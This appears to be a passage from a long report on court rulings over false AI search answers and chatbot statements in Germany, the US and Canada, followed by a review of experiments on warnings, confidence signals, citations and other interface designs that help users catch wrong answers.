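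In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a web page falsely calls a plumber a thief, the plumber can sue the page's author, but not Google for listing the page, even if Google knows the accusation is false. A company that creates or develops a statement, even in part, does not have this protection and can be sued for it like anyone else.

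European rules give more weight to complaints. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores material for its users isn't liable for it until it learns that the material is illegal, and it must then act quickly. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set a similar rule for search engines, which don't have to check pages before listing them and must act only when somebody points out a violation that is obvious at first glance. Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), later summarised the reasons: people couldn't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and a search engine can't easily establish the facts because it has no contact with the people who wrote the pages.

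The federal judges had already ruled in 2013 on offending words produced by Google's own software, the autocomplete feature that suggests ways to finish a query. They held that Google was responsible for the suggestions in principle, but had to act only after learning of a possible violation.

These rules fit copied answers fairly well, since the words have an author, but software can cut off an important part of the text. The article on the penny challenge included a warning not to attempt it, and its author could hardly be blamed for Alexa leaving that out.

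It is harder to hold someone responsible for a generated answer, because the false sentence may not appear on any page. Google's AI Overviews fairly often contain claims that the cited pages don't support, though many of those claims are true. When one is false and damaging, the victim can't sue the people who wrote the cited pages, because they never said it. If Google also counts as a mere intermediary, the victim has nobody to sue. At a US Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect content that AI generates itself, but this was a remark, not a ruling.

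### The Munich publishers

The most detailed court decision on AI Overviews so far is the Munich ruling on two publishers that Google's system had confused with other firms. One is a publishing house with 12 imprints that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. Its subsidiary, the other publisher, produces books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

On 20 January 2026, a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". Google's autocomplete suggested "scam" to people who typed the name. According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and demanding payment from people who had already paid. The overview also linked the publishers to other companies. A search six days later produced an overview with the further claim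 that the shop billed people for services after phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers then tried to get a correction:

- On 2 February, their lawyers sent Google a formal demand by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in.
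- On 10 February, a new search still produced an overview that was similar in its main points.
- On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

Sometime after the complaint, Google began showing different overviews, some of which included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm.

The publishers applied for a preliminary injunction, a fast court order for which a sworn statement can be enough evidence. On 28 May, LG München I granted most of what they asked for. Google may not repeat the claims and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order doesn't award damages, which the publishers hadn't requested.

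The publishers lost on two points. One was a claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection company. The court didn't consider the claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The other was an accusation that didn't appear in either overview, although readers might have inferred it.

### Why the court called the overview Google's own

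Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information automatically, so it should have to act only on an obvious violation. It said the complaint hadn't revealed one, because nobody could tell at a glance whether the publishers had links to the other firms. It also pointed to real reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service.

The court disagreed and treated the overview as Google's own statement for two reasons. First, the overview answered the question with "Yes", then gave a summary, a list of the scam's supposed features and advice on what to do, in an order and wording that came from none of the linked pages. Second, Google had chosen to offer this AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

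The court gave more weight to the second reason, that the overview made claims the search results didn't contain. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or said that they kept changing names among them, so Google was the only possible source of those claims.

The judgment suggests that Google could be liable even if an overview faithfully repeated a false page. Some of the accusations, such as ignoring customers' letters, might have come from customer reviews. The court still held Google responsible for them, because Google had used the reviews to make its own statements and couldn't show that those statements were true.

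Once the court had decided that the overview was Google's own content, the protection for companies that store other people's material no longer applied. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the provider is then in principle liable as if it had written the text. The court also said that the reasons for treating search engines more leniently don't apply to overviews, because Google can check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, and because the list of links already makes the web usable without overviews. Google's lawyers said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

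The court considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. A victim couldn't sue the website owners, because they hadn't made the statement. If establishing the truth took some investigation, Google wouldn't have to remove the statement, so the victim would have no effective remedy.

Google also argued that users can see from the links that an overview rests on other people's pages, and that they know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and need to check. The court replied that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused just because readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page, and to teasers on news sites. An overview is also complete in itself and contains no hint that it may be unreliable, so users normally have no reason to check it. The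 court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link anyway.

Evidence that people rarely open the links in an overview supports the court's view of users. But the court relied on the law about headlines, not on studies of behaviour. It also said little about the label identifying the text as an AI overview. A clearer warning might have strengthened Google's argument, although a warning that few people act on would protect Google more than it protects the publishers.

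News reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. Connor (2026) wrote in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges had made tech giants responsible for the content of AI answers. The court didn't decide whether Google is liable from the moment a false overview appears. It said one might consider requiring Google to check only after a complaint, but went no further because the publishers had complained twice. It clearly rejected limiting that duty to obvious violations.

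Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), so a higher court may still rule differently.

### A different reading in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin regional court ruled in Google's favour in a dispute about perfume (LG Berlin II, 2026). When people asked Google for "scent twins", cheap imitations of well-known perfumes, AI Overviews and AI Mode listed some and linked to their sellers. A company that sells the original brands argued that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly.

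| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Did Google make the false statements itself? | Did Google use the trademarks in its own commercial communication? |
| How a typical user sees the text | A complete answer that gives no reason to check | A summary of other people's pages |
| What determines the content | Google's AI and algorithms | What third parties have published |
| Failure to act on a complaint | Google had been told and didn't check | The perfume company left this out of its case |

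The two outcomes are compatible. The question in trademark law is whether a company is using a brand to promote its own business, and few people would think that Google sells imitation perfume. The Berlin case also involved no invented claim, because the linked pages did compare the imitations with the originals. A system that summarises such pages can therefore be an intermediary in one case and the source of a false accusation in another.

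The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. LG Berlin II held that users would recognise an overview as a new format for search results even if it didn't refer to its sources. It also found that Google doesn't steer the content or influence which sources the AI uses. This second finding seems doubtful, because Google's systems rank the pages and select material from them, and Hu and colleagues found signs that Google also holds back some finished overviews. The judges may have meant only that Google doesn't favour particular sellers, since the perfume company had offered no evidence that it does.

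### A clinic's chatbot and a confused professor

A higher court had already ruled on a company's own chatbot in a case involving Aesthetify, a German cosmetic clinic owned by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, the clinic's chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications, calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then aesthetic medicine, then aesthetic treatments. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the last two specialist titles don't exist.

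The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic and has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, dated 12 May 2026. The clinic said an outside firm had built the chatbot using only text from the clinic's website, and that the website had never called the two men specialists. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could tell why it had given those answers, and that customers know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles.

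The court held that the chatbot was merely a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with customers, even though no human had decided on each answer. The clinic had set the chatbot's limits and had shown its control by quickly reprogramming it after the complaint. The court ordered the clinic to stop using the titles and to pay the association €260 in costs. In June, the judgment was not final because the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

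The Hamm ruling is easier to accept than the Munich one. The clinic used the chatbot to win customers, and the answers concerned its own doctors, whose qualifications it knew. Google can't know the facts about every company people search for.

In September 2026, a regional court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. On 28 August, a colleague told him what came up in searches for his name and the German word for a suspension from work. The AI Mode answer was that he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had been involved in several employment cases. All of this concerned a different former professor.

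The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help either. On 24 September, the court banned three versions of the text. It noted that Google could easily have checked the statements, and that Google's own AI would have identified them as false if Google had entered the doctor's objections into it.

That last suggestion is a poor general test, because a model may also accept a false objection. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, is safer. In this case Google had a detailed complaint and apparently did neither.

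Companies may also be able to use antitrust law to challenge false AI search texts. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that Frankfurt's regional court considers this possible under certain conditions, because a dominant search engine could unfairly obstruct a business by misinforming its potential customers.

### Cases in the United States and Canada

North American courts have decided less. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in 2025, alleging that its AI models made false statements about him, including invented accusations of crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that on 24 July 2026 Google lost its attempt to end the case early. At that stage, a US court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could justify a remedy. The decision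 therefore lets Starbuck continue his suit but doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025. It alleges that an AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove those cancellations, it will have evidence that particular people believed the statement and acted on it, which many defamation plaintiffs lack.

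The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has made a claim against Google over an AI Overview that falsely described him as a sex offender. He says the system confused him with another man and that a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert because of the error. The Munich and Aachen cases also involve mix-ups between similar names or stories.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on the merits of a comparable claim, Walters v. OpenAI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors and the journalist had doubted the answer. The court also found no proof that OpenAI was at fault or that Walters was harmed.

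The Munich court rejected a similar argument. The cases differ partly in law, since the publishers wanted an order to stop and didn't have to show fault, while Walters wanted damages. They also differ because the journalist checked and found the mistake, whereas the Munich court had to consider ordinary searchers who might not.

A Canadian customer won compensation for a wrong answer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It said he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow refunds after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

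In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the Munich and Hamm judges reached much the same conclusions about checking and about autonomous software.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early signs that companies will be strictly liable for what their chatbots say on their own websites. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, as the law firm partly acknowledges. The paper also describes a California law, AB 316, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have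 foreseen it, or whether others share the blame.

### Would liability suppress useful answers?

The main argument for making the search company liable is that it is best placed to prevent the harm. The publishers couldn't change Google's model, and the owners of the linked pages had said nothing wrong. Users could have checked the answer, but thousands of them would have had to repeat work that Google could do once. Google also earns money from the service, so it seems fair for it to bear some of the cost of mistakes.

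The main argument against holding providers liable is that a company facing lawsuits may withhold good answers along with bad ones. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach for this reason in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), and warns that treating every generated response as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. It also cites a European code of practice on AI-generated content, which emphasises transparency and risk management and doesn't treat AI companies as having written everything their models produce. The code is weak support because it doesn't establish whom a defamed person can sue.

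The earlier formula for when a system should answer shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a wrong answer about a company does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold is 90%, as in the example about medicines. But suppose Google receives only a tenth of the benefit, perhaps through advertising:

| Share of the harm Google pays for | How sure it must be before answering pays |
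|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A tenth | 90% |
| All | 98.9% |

Without liability, Google gains from any answer that has some chance of being right. With full liability, it would withhold answers that are 95% likely to be right, even though these do more good than harm on average. Partial liability gives the best result, but in practice no court can calculate how much of the harm Google should be liable for.

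The German orders are probably far from the bottom row. After Google ignored or rejected complaints, the orders required it to stop making particular statements, but they didn't award damages. Having to pay for every false sentence about anyone would be quite different. Also, when Google withholds an overview, users still get the ranked list.

The Hamm case shows how a correction can remove true information. The clinic told its chatbot to answer neutrally when anyone asked about specialists, and added a filter that blocks the German word for "specialist". This stops the false claims, but presumably also stops the chatbot from saying that other doctors at the clinic are specialists, and the clinic's website had advertised several who were.

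Liability could also make it harder to warn people about dishonest businesses. When someone searches for a shop's name and "scam", customer reviews are often the only source of information about bad experiences. Under the Munich ruling, Google must be able to show that damaging factual claims are true, and anonymous reviews aren't enough. But a review site doesn't have to verify its users' posts until somebody complains. A dishonest shop could therefore find it easier to get an accurate overview removed than the reviews it draws on.

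The duty to check after a complaint may matter more than who counts as the author, as Grünecker also suggests. If Google had compared each disputed sentence with its sources, it would have caught the invented connection in Munich. Deleting whatever anyone complained about would benefit honest publishers and dishonest shops equally.

### Harm to the person who asked

Defamation law protects people and companies from false statements about them, but it does not cover harm to someone who acts on a wrong answer. If an overview had told the pregnant woman that Alka-Seltzer was safe, nobody's reputation would have suffered. To win compensation, she would probably have to show that Google owed her a duty of care and had been careless, that she took the tablet because of the overview, and that the tablet caused the harm.

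Courts have long been reluctant to hold publishers liable when wrong information harms readers. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people had used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. In a 2021 case against the Austrian newspaper Krone, a column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

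A search company may not get the same treatment as the publisher of the mushroom book, because the publisher relied on an outside author, whereas Google's own model writes its overviews in reply to one person's question. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, including AI. But according to their preamble, information isn't a product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose in a generated answer is a fault in the software or bad information.

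Moffatt succeeded because the answer came from a company he was buying from, the loss was easy to calculate, and a record of the conversation survived. Few people who get bad medical advice from a search engine have all three. DLA Piper mentions US lawsuits that rely on other legal grounds, such as product liability claims for alleged harm to mental health and claims that a chatbot practised medicine or law without a licence.

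The Hamm case suggests another approach, because a consumer association could sue without finding a patient whom the chatbot had misled. The suit succeeded under a law against misleading commercial practices, and the chatbot was promoting the clinic's own services. An overview about heartburn tablets may not count as promotion. The EU's AI Act didn't help the Munich publishers, since the court noted that it would at most let them complain to a regulator.

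### Answers that change before anyone can prove them

Anyone who takes a wrong answer to court must first prove that it appeared. This is simple with a newspaper, but LG Berlin II noted that Google generates its overviews afresh for every search, so they can't be reliably reproduced. In Munich, Google wouldn't confirm that its system had shown the two overviews, so the publishers had to rely on emails with copies attached and a printout of a later results page. Pfitzer advises people to take a screenshot showing the search terms, date and time, because they may never see the same answer again. Someone who heard the answer from a smart speaker can't take a screenshot and has no record unless the company keeps a transcript that they can see.

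When an answer changes, it is also hard to tell whether the company has corrected the mistake. Google argued in Munich that the publishers no longer needed an injunction because the disputed text had stopped appearing. The court said that Google hadn't made a legally binding promise and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce the same claims again. In Aachen, the doctor found similar texts when he added other words to his search.

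Even a corrected answer can do some damage. The later overviews in Munich accurately told readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious firm, but they still mentioned the two together. Someone who skims the answer might remember only that the shop had something to do with a scam.

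## Which design changes reduce the harm?

A court can order a company to stop repeating a false answer, but many people may have read it by then. Changes to the interface could help readers notice the mistake or prevent the system from giving the answer at all.

A useful design change makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones to the same extent. If most answers are right, a warning that makes people doubt every answer may do more harm than good.

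### What a general warning costs

Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones (all numbers in this example are invented). Without a warning, people accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A general disclaimer makes them a fifth less likely to accept any answer. A confidence signal instead marks 125 answers as doubtful, and people become half as likely to accept those. If the signal is accurate, 80 of the marked answers are wrong and only 45 are right.

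| | Right answers accepted, of 900 | Wrong answers accepted, of 100 | Right answers lost per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 810 | 80 | – |
| General disclaimer | 648 | 64 | 10 |
| 125 answers marked at random | 759 | 75 | 10 |
| 125 answers marked accurately | 790 | 48 | 0.6 |

The disclaimer leads people to reject ten right answers for every mistake it prevents, and marking answers at random is no better. Even if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as in the earlier example about medicines, the disclaimer does slightly more harm than good. This comparison counts every rejected right answer as completely lost, though some people would find the same answer elsewhere.

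A disclaimer could do better than this if it makes people think harder rather than just trust less. Bo, Wan and Anderson found some evidence of that in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They asked 400 people to solve two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

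The reminder made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar questions. This may be because a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, while a photograph of a jar doesn't, since some of the beans are hidden. A question about a drug dose is more like the jar questions, because most people can't work out the answer by thinking harder.

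Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting doubtful words and giving hints instead of a stated answer. Both reduced reliance on bad advice in some cases, but neither reliably helped people tell good advice from bad. A later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), calls the experiment the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more easily than behaviour. The result on the logic questions is a partial exception.

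Longer warnings have a similar problem. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed some of their 500 US participants only the familiar warning quoted in the title. The others first read a series of cards about specific risks, with examples from health conversations. The cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on one. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any answers, so the experiment can't show whether the cards would have prevented mistakes.

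### Hedges and confidence scores

A warning on a particular answer can be more useful than a general one, if it appears on the answers that need it. Kim and colleagues tested such warnings in their 2024 experiment, where people with an AI system answered medical questions less accurately than people without one. The system was right on half of the eight yes-or-no questions. For one group, some of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

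Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. They compared plain answers with three displays of the model's uncertainty: one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a separate score for each argument, and red shading on doubtful words.

| Signal | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the signal | Right answers accepted, without and with the signal |
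|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | 56%, 48% | 92%, 89% |
| "It's not clear, but…" | 67%, 52% | 95%, 83% |
| One score | 52%, 55% | 83%, 77% |
| Score for each argument | 52%, 52% | 83%, 82% |
| Shaded words | 52%, 57% | 83%, 89% |

The first-person hedge did best, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 8 percentage points and of right ones by 3. Kim and colleagues treated this breakdown as exploratory. The benefit depends on how often the system is wrong. If 900 of 1,000 answers were right and all of them carried the hedge, users would accept about 27 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones at these rates. To be useful, a system would have to use the hedge only for answers that are unusually likely to be wrong.

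Overall, people who saw first-person hedges got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges and 74% for people who had no AI. The hedges therefore prevented most of the loss in accuracy caused by a system that was wrong half the time. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends such phrases to designers, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's own users.

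None of the displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested improved accuracy. Shading words made people agree with the model more often overall, and the diagram made them less likely to open a link, which they did on 32% of questions instead of 56%. One participant said they hadn't checked because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". The confidence scores may simply have been poor, because the researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates even when it was confidently wrong. Highlighting did much better in the car experiment, where the researchers had picked an error the model was unsure about.

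Small differences in wording can also have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 84% of answers that began with "I am sure it's", 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% of those that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The last phrase therefore works much like a refusal to answer. The figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 52% is large enough to take seriously.

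*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent experiment, helps explain why accurate signals matter. Each of 5,151 US adults who use AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed confidence as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a phrase, while others showed only source icons or no signal.

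People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell the difference. They rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of which answers were right, and the low-confidence signals lowered ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. Since people responded slightly to these uninformative signals, accurate ones could have helped a little, although the experiment measured opinions of a screenshot rather than decisions.

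It is also unclear how people interpret confidence scores. In interviews with eight people aged 16 to 29, Warren and colleagues found that participants variously understood a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it matched its source. Another participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, which would give them a reason not to check it themselves.

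### Do people read the sources or just notice them?

Citations could do more than hedges to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because people can check whether the cited page supports or contradicts the answer. But this only works if they read the page.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to research a controversial subject, such as universal health care, with a chatbot and write a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the same source details in one of four layouts:

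| Layout | Times a person hovered over a source | Times a person clicked on one |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears when the pointer is over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
| List below the answer | 26.7 | not stated |
| Sidebar beside the answer | 24.0 | not stated |

People hovered far more over the visible lists, but some of that may be accidental, because a pointer crosses a large card more easily than a small citation. In every layout, most people opened no sources, although they were writing an essay and had been told to use credible information. People clicked least on the preview cards, perhaps because the title and few lines of text seemed sufficient.

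People who saw the sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the proposal they were researching than people who saw no sources. They also rated the chatbot as more credible when the sidebar held more citations, so people may count citations instead of reading them. But both results come from a large set of statistical tests, most of which found nothing. The topics also had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether any layout helped people reject false answers.

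Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that some people do more than count the links but read only their titles. Participants said they had used the linked pages for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked on a link for only about a third. One said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. Checking titles takes a second and will sometimes catch a mistake, but a title is unlikely to mention an exception or a maximum dose.

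Łajewska (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, found that people gave lower ratings when explanations of an answer's source, confidence and limits were faulty, but their ratings didn't seem to depend on the quality of the answer itself. How the explanations were presented made no clear difference. *Seeing to Think?* (2026), a controlled experiment on source displays, concludes that their design can support or hinder critical engagement when there is a lot of information on the screen.

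Showing the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim it supports is probably the most promising approach. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted this because it would save them from searching a whole page. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which evidence that opened within the answer got more attention than ordinary links. An excerpt can still mislead if it leaves out a warning, as featured snippets did.

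### Giving back part of the list

A system can also show two answers from separate sources. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers always match. People would then see an uncontradicted mistake on 1% of questions, down from 10% with a single answer, but they would have to resolve a disagreement on 18%. If half of each answer's errors come from a shared source, people would see an uncontradicted mistake on about 5% of questions and a disagreement on about 10%.

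People may be willing to look at more than one answer, as they were in the earlier laboratory study that showed them a box of five answers. But that study didn't test whether seeing several answers helped people reject a false one.

Stating that sources disagree takes less space. For the drug dose, Warren and colleagues used the low-confidence phrase "not all the sources I checked agree". People gave answers with source icons and a phrase about confidence the highest ratings for providing enough information to judge accuracy, though these answers were clearly ahead of only one other design. For the physics problem, the researchers used a similar phrase about possible "disagreement in the math world" over a calculation with Newton's second law. If a real system attached such warnings to settled facts, people would quickly learn to ignore them.

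When a question has several meanings, a system can ask which one the person intended. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how asking such questions affects people's scrutiny of recommendations. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. Each participant received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for the lock.

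| | Without clarifying questions | With clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Right recommendations accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Participants who answered the questions felt better understood, were more satisfied and checked less. They missed mistakes more often in the part of the decision they had just been asked about, accepting 60% of recommendations with a mistake there and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

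The researchers planted the mistakes, so the clarifying questions had no chance to prevent any. In real use, clarifying questions are meant to lower the error rate. Because acceptance of wrong answers rose by a third, the error rate would have to fall by more than a quarter for fewer people to be misled. That should be easy when someone asks for a nurse advice line without naming their insurer, but it is much less likely when the question is already clear.

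Another approach is to keep the list and encourage people to use more of it. In *Seek and You Shall Find*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) asked 170 participants to decide whether a medical treatment worked, and gave some of them a sidebar next to ordinary search results. The sidebar suggested better searches, reminded participants to compare sources, and prompted those who hadn't opened a result within 20 seconds.

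The sidebar group opened 2.6 results on average, compared with 1.3 for the group without it, and ran 75% more searches. In each group, 73% reached the right conclusion. The sidebar group did slightly better on harder questions and slightly worse on easy ones, though the numbers for each question were small. Extra reading may have made some people doubt a correct answer on the easy questions. People who get a single answer have more to gain from a second source, so the sidebar might help them more, but Bink and colleagues have not tested that.

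### What could work in speech

Most of these remedies need a screen, but a smart speaker can still name its source aloud. Saying "according to the NHS" takes less than two seconds. The German experiments with Alexa's voice suggest that this may mainly help listeners reject bad sources they recognise. Naming a source can also mislead them, as when Alexa attributed false claims to fact checkers.

A spoken clarifying question such as "Do you mean the video player, the hero or the village?" takes about four seconds. The person then waits about 22 seconds in total, allowing two seconds for a reply and 16 for the answer. That is slightly less than the average of 24 seconds for hearing one result for each meaning in turn. Zheng and colleagues tested only typed conversations, so it is unclear whether listeners would also become less careful.

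Repeating the subject of the question is even quicker. An answer that begins "Alka-Seltzer in pregnancy" lets the woman notice if the smart speaker misheard her. Putting the verdict or warning first adds no time and protects people who stop listening early.

Sending links to a phone would let people check the answer later, but few are likely to do so. Even people searching on a screen rarely click the links in AI Overviews, and someone who is cooking has more reason not to. A saved copy of the answer might be more valuable than the links, because it would give people evidence if the answer harmed them. Neither helps someone who can't read a screen, unless the phone can read the message aloud. None of the experiments above tested these spoken remedies in everyday use.

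### Withholding the answer

Google already withholds single answers on some sensitive subjects. This may be why AI Overviews were much rarer for political than for health searches in the 2026 audit of trending searches, but the gap may also reflect the kinds of searches people made. Google does show overviews for health questions, including most of those in the pregnancy audit.

Like a general disclaimer, withholding all answers on a subject affects good and bad answers alike. Checking each answer can be more selective. In the pregnancy audit, the overviews Google hid were off topic far more often than those it showed, so its check seems to catch some bad answers. The audit doesn't show how many good answers the check also hides.

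On a screen, people who don't get an overview still have the list of links. The field experiment that hid overviews at random in effect tested withholding all of them, and judging by participants' satisfaction, they lost very little. People may lose more on some subjects, such as pregnancy and baby care, where ordinary links led to low-rated sites more often than overview citations did. Hiding a good overview there could send someone to a worse page.

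Someone who asks a smart speaker a question may get no answer, or may conclude that none exists, as the woman who asked Alexa about home runs did. The speaker could at least say whether it misheard the question, found no reliable source or doesn't answer questions on that subject. Chatbots, meanwhile, now answer more of the questions they are asked, at least in the broadcasters' tests on news.

### Costs to users and companies

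Checking takes time, and on most questions it only confirms that the answer was right. Bo and colleagues found that giving people hints instead of answers made them more self-reliant but significantly slower. The extra time may be worthwhile for a student, but hardly for someone who wants to convert cups to grams.

Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer some remedies. Clarifying questions made people more satisfied, even though they accepted more mistakes. First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers, but lowered their willingness to rely on the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A company that judges designs by user satisfaction could therefore choose clarifying questions, which make people less careful. Companies also have a reason to avoid links to other sites, because these take people away from their own pages.

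Overconfidence can also make a company lose people's trust, but only if they learn that an answer was wrong, and in ordinary use they often don't. When Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were right, trust fell further on average among people who had seen high-confidence signals. One interviewee said that after a confident mistake, "I would probably not use AI again."

The evidence on hedges, confidence scores, source layouts and clarifying questions comes almost entirely from experiments with paid participants, most lasting under half an hour. Bo and colleagues mention a classroom study in which a persistent disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance, but they warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every day. Of the remedies in this section, only hiding overviews has been tested in a randomised trial on people's everyday searches, and that trial measured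 clicks and satisfaction, not mistakes. Search companies could test the other remedies on real searches for months, but they would have to establish which answers were wrong.
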